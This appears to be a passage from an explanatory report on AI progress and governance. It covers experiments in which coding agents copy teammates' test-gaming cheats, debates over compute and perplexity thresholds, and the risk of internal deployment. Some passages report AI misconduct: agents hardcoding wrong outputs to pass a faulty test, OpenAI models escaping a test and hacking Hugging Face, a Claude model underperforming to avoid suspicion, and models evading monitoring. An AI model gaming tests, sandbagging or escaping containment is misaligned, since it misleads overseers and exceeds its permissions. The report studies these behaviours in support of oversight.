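Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of visible tests, but one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or dishonestly by making its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

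In most team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. Software usually marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it did not. These results all come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, though from several experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
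| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always marked as rejected | 34% |

One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. In a separate test, Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no example to copy. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their record was empty and they had not been told this. But a third of agents cheated even after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had rejected, so finding a method that works in the record probably matters too.

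Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the amount of cheating depends heavily on the task.

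Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. The habit could also last within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

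Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat when it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may reflect its training, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments are also artificial, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and no agent had an honest way to pass.

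They still show that Shulman and Sandberg's hardware overhang argument leaves out how copies of an artificial researcher can influence one another, because it treats the copies only as an amount of labour. Testing a single copy of the model Vaid studied would not have revealed this influence.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor based their alternative to the compute-centric view on how people adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

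*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides on the paper use software as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Adoption begins with individuals who make simple apps and might end with software tailored to each person. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A hospital gains nothing from a better model until someone builds a suitable product, the hospital buys it and the staff change how they work. Forecasts based on compute deal mainly with invention.

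Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks as a guide to AI's effects. According to *Lab vs. Life*, their reason is that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like complex professional work. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and think people and organisations can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. They would rather make societies more resilient to accidents and misuse than take drastic measures against superintelligence.

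The economic part of this prediction has held up so far. As Todd noted, AI had not had a large effect on output or employment by October 2026. The NCSC's advice also fits their emphasis on resilience, since ordinary precautions stop most of the new attacks. Reorganising a company around AI takes much longer than starting to use a chatbot, so adoption can be slow even though ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled in about 17 months. That count includes people who only ask for a recipe once a week.

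Their prediction is less convincing for AI research. An AI company can use its own models as soon as they work, without waiting for a customer or a regulator, so the usual delays between invention and adoption are short. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. The qualification is reasonable, but it excludes the case that most worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is therefore weak evidence against a sudden takeoff inside an AI company.

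In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but organisations to limit how fast society changes. They said AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, citing their first tests, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers agents wrote. The same day, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for the acceleration of AI research. Both could be right, because AI can save researchers a lot of time on tasks that are easy to check while people still choose the questions, and because Anthropic was also counting on future models.

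### What happens before release

Gradual release gives the public experience only with released models. Anthropic's strongest known model, for example, was still unreleased in November 2026. Users' complaints exposed a chatbot's flattery, but those users would have no contact with an agent doing research inside a company.

After the test that Christiano later described in Toronto, the UK AI Security Institute warned that harm may also come from capable agents "operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting" when they exceed their permissions (uktech.news, 2026).

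The single-project scenario could therefore still happen after years of public release. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, people outside are six months behind at the ordinary pace of research. If AI made research ten times as fast, they would be behind by five years of ordinary progress, and what they had learned from the public models might no longer apply. Rivals a few months behind could still prevent one company from dominating, as Hanson expected, but only if they caught up before the leader's advantage became decisive.

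## Why do laws still measure AI by training compute, and does it work?

A company needs an enormous amount of computation to train a model, even one it never releases, and officials can ask about that computation before training begins. Several laws therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

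Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made a detailed case for governing AI through compute. They compared it with the other things AI developers need, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure. Chips are easier to govern, for four reasons:

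- Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts of power.
- Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- A single company makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips.

A developer can also work out a model's training compute before training begins, whereas it can test the model's abilities only once the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would take about a thousand of these chips a year, and a run of 10^26 would take about ten thousand. A developer would have to plan a run of either size in advance.

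This case draws partly on compute-based forecasting. Sastry and colleagues had to show that compute matters, so they cited scaling laws, Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and the rapid growth of training runs. But their argument doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power or any date for human-level AI, so it would hold even if Moravec had been wrong about both.

Convenience seems to have mattered more. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that effective compute and tests of a model's abilities are better guides to risk than raw training compute. They still preferred raw compute as a first filter because it is much easier to measure, and to measure early. OpenAI had given a similar reason in 2018 for focusing on compute when tracking AI progress.

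### The main thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer tells the government about the training run, how it protects the model's weights, and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model, reduces its risks, secures it and reports serious incidents | In force. These duties began in August 2025 |
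| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | The developer publishes a report with each new model and tells the state about critical safety incidents. If its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it also publishes a safety framework and follows it | In force since January 2026 |

The European threshold is more flexible than California's. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the Commission can also classify a model below that figure as posing such a risk, using what the Act calls "indicators and benchmarks". In California, a model just under 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

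SB 53 may soon change. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that, like California's, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

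### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against these thresholds early on in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. No model then in use was known to have reached 10^26, so the American rule guarded against future dangers but did not cover the models people were already using. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given amount of compute.

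Her main objection was that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for a fixed threshold. She cited small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This example is weaker than it looks, because thresholds are set in operations, not parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters would use as much compute as BLOOM if it trained on 22 times as much text.

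But algorithmic progress supports her conclusion. Suppose some dangerous ability took 10^26 FLOP to reach in October 2023, when the American order appeared. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, the same ability would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about 5 × 10^23. By now, training a model with that ability could take well below even the European threshold.

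Sastry and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They expected the compute needed for any particular ability to fall, but the compute needed for the best model of the day to keep rising, so a threshold would still cover the leading models. That helps more if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before than if it comes from a known one, such as the ability to design a pathogen, because a pathogen is just as deadly when a smaller model designs it.

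Developers can also make a model more capable without exceeding the threshold. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, which uses compute that training thresholds don't count, or they can use a large model to train a small one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both methods among the threats to compute thresholds.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and nobody had scaling laws for it. Developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so their advice is outdated. SB 53 counts post-training compute towards its threshold, and according to a recital in the EU AI Act, regulators should count it too.

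Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that a threshold should only be used to select models for closer examination, and that the developer's obligations should then depend on test results. This is a good answer to the worry about harmless models above the threshold, since their developers only have to do some paperwork and testing. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody examines it closely.

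Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, based on an index of several measures. That would keep up with progress, but developers would no longer know before training whether the rules would apply to them. It would also cover the same share of models however many were dangerous.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and said that a threshold of 10^26 can miss powerful models. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead.

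Cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about 15 months if it improves sixfold. Lawmakers would then have to cut the threshold again.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller companies. In October he wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he added that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their small rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The EconoTimes article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this estimate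 is much too high for most of Anthropic's models, though the company's largest may come closer.

If the price of compute has fallen as Cotra expected in 2020, a dollar now buys about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would then cost about $17 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP about $170 million, not counting experiments or salaries. By this rough estimate, a law that starts at 10^25 FLOP would not currently apply to a couple of students in a garage. But the price keeps falling, so Sacks is right that a fixed threshold would cover more and more companies.

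*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, about twice the 81 that will have exceeded 10^26. Regulators using the lower threshold would have to examine all 165, and more models would cross it each year than the year before.

Defenders of thresholds argue that they benefit small developers. Heim and Koessler note that training compute tracks cost, so a threshold places the duties on companies that can afford them and exempts everyone else. Whether this works depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's objection by copying SB 53, which adds a revenue test for its heaviest duties.

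Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that burden its smaller competitors more than itself, but a lower threshold would bring more of its own models under the law.

Compute thresholds are only a small part of what Anthropic wants. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. A threshold could determine which companies these rules apply to, but regulators also need a way to measure the speed of development in order to limit it.

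### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes basing limits on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. Companies would agree on a limit and promise not to exceed it until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

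Pachocki expects powerful new abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. A loss of 0.69 would raise that to about 50%.

Unlike a compute threshold, this limit accounts for better pretraining methods. If a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model's loss doesn't change, so the saving doesn't help it stay within the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

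Comparing companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the word "chocolate" a probability of 25%. One treats it as a single token, for a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69 per token. The models predict the word equally well, but the second looks much more advanced. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

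A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives the word "zebra" a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite if the word appears even once in the test text, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that immediately, but a company might use a subtler trick, such as an unusual training objective or an odd way of splitting text. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

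Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought a limit based on perplexity had serious weaknesses. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also warned that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

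Larsen and colleagues share the first concern. They think post-training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AIs despite the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also warn of an overhang, this time of methods instead of chips. If a limit holds for two years while researchers make pretraining three times as efficient each year, a company can train a model with nine times the effective compute on the chips it already has once the limit ends. Someone might also leak or steal the unused methods before then. They still support the proposal, because a delay gives people time to prepare and companies could amend a weak standard later, but they would prefer it to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

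### Capability tests and research compute

Besides loss, Kaplan suggested tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring overall ability would include the gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses. The other two measures are closer to what people fear, which is an AI that escapes control or improves itself too fast for anyone to follow.

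All three are easier to dispute than a count of operations. A company that wants a low capability score can test its model with poor instructions or too few attempts. A model may also underperform on its own, as a Claude Mythos model did to avoid suspicion. Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring have the same weakness, and Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing tests.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend on a company's private records. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's records, but reported that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

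Using several measures makes cheating harder, since a company would have to distort all of them. But the measures can disagree, as they did for GPT-4.5 and o3, so companies would need to decide beforehand which one takes precedence.

Another approach is to limit how much of its compute a company may use to make AI more capable. As a first step, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute. A limit would cover experiments as well as the final training run, which fits the evidence that better methods depend on compute. Larsen and colleagues point out that this approach creates an overhang too, because a company that breaks the agreement can switch its chips back to research.

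A company could also relabel its research as customer work, because an AI agent that writes code for a customer can run on the same chips as one that writes code for the company's next model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. To enforce a limit on research compute, inspectors would need the owner's records of how the chips were used, which are much harder to check than the number of chips.
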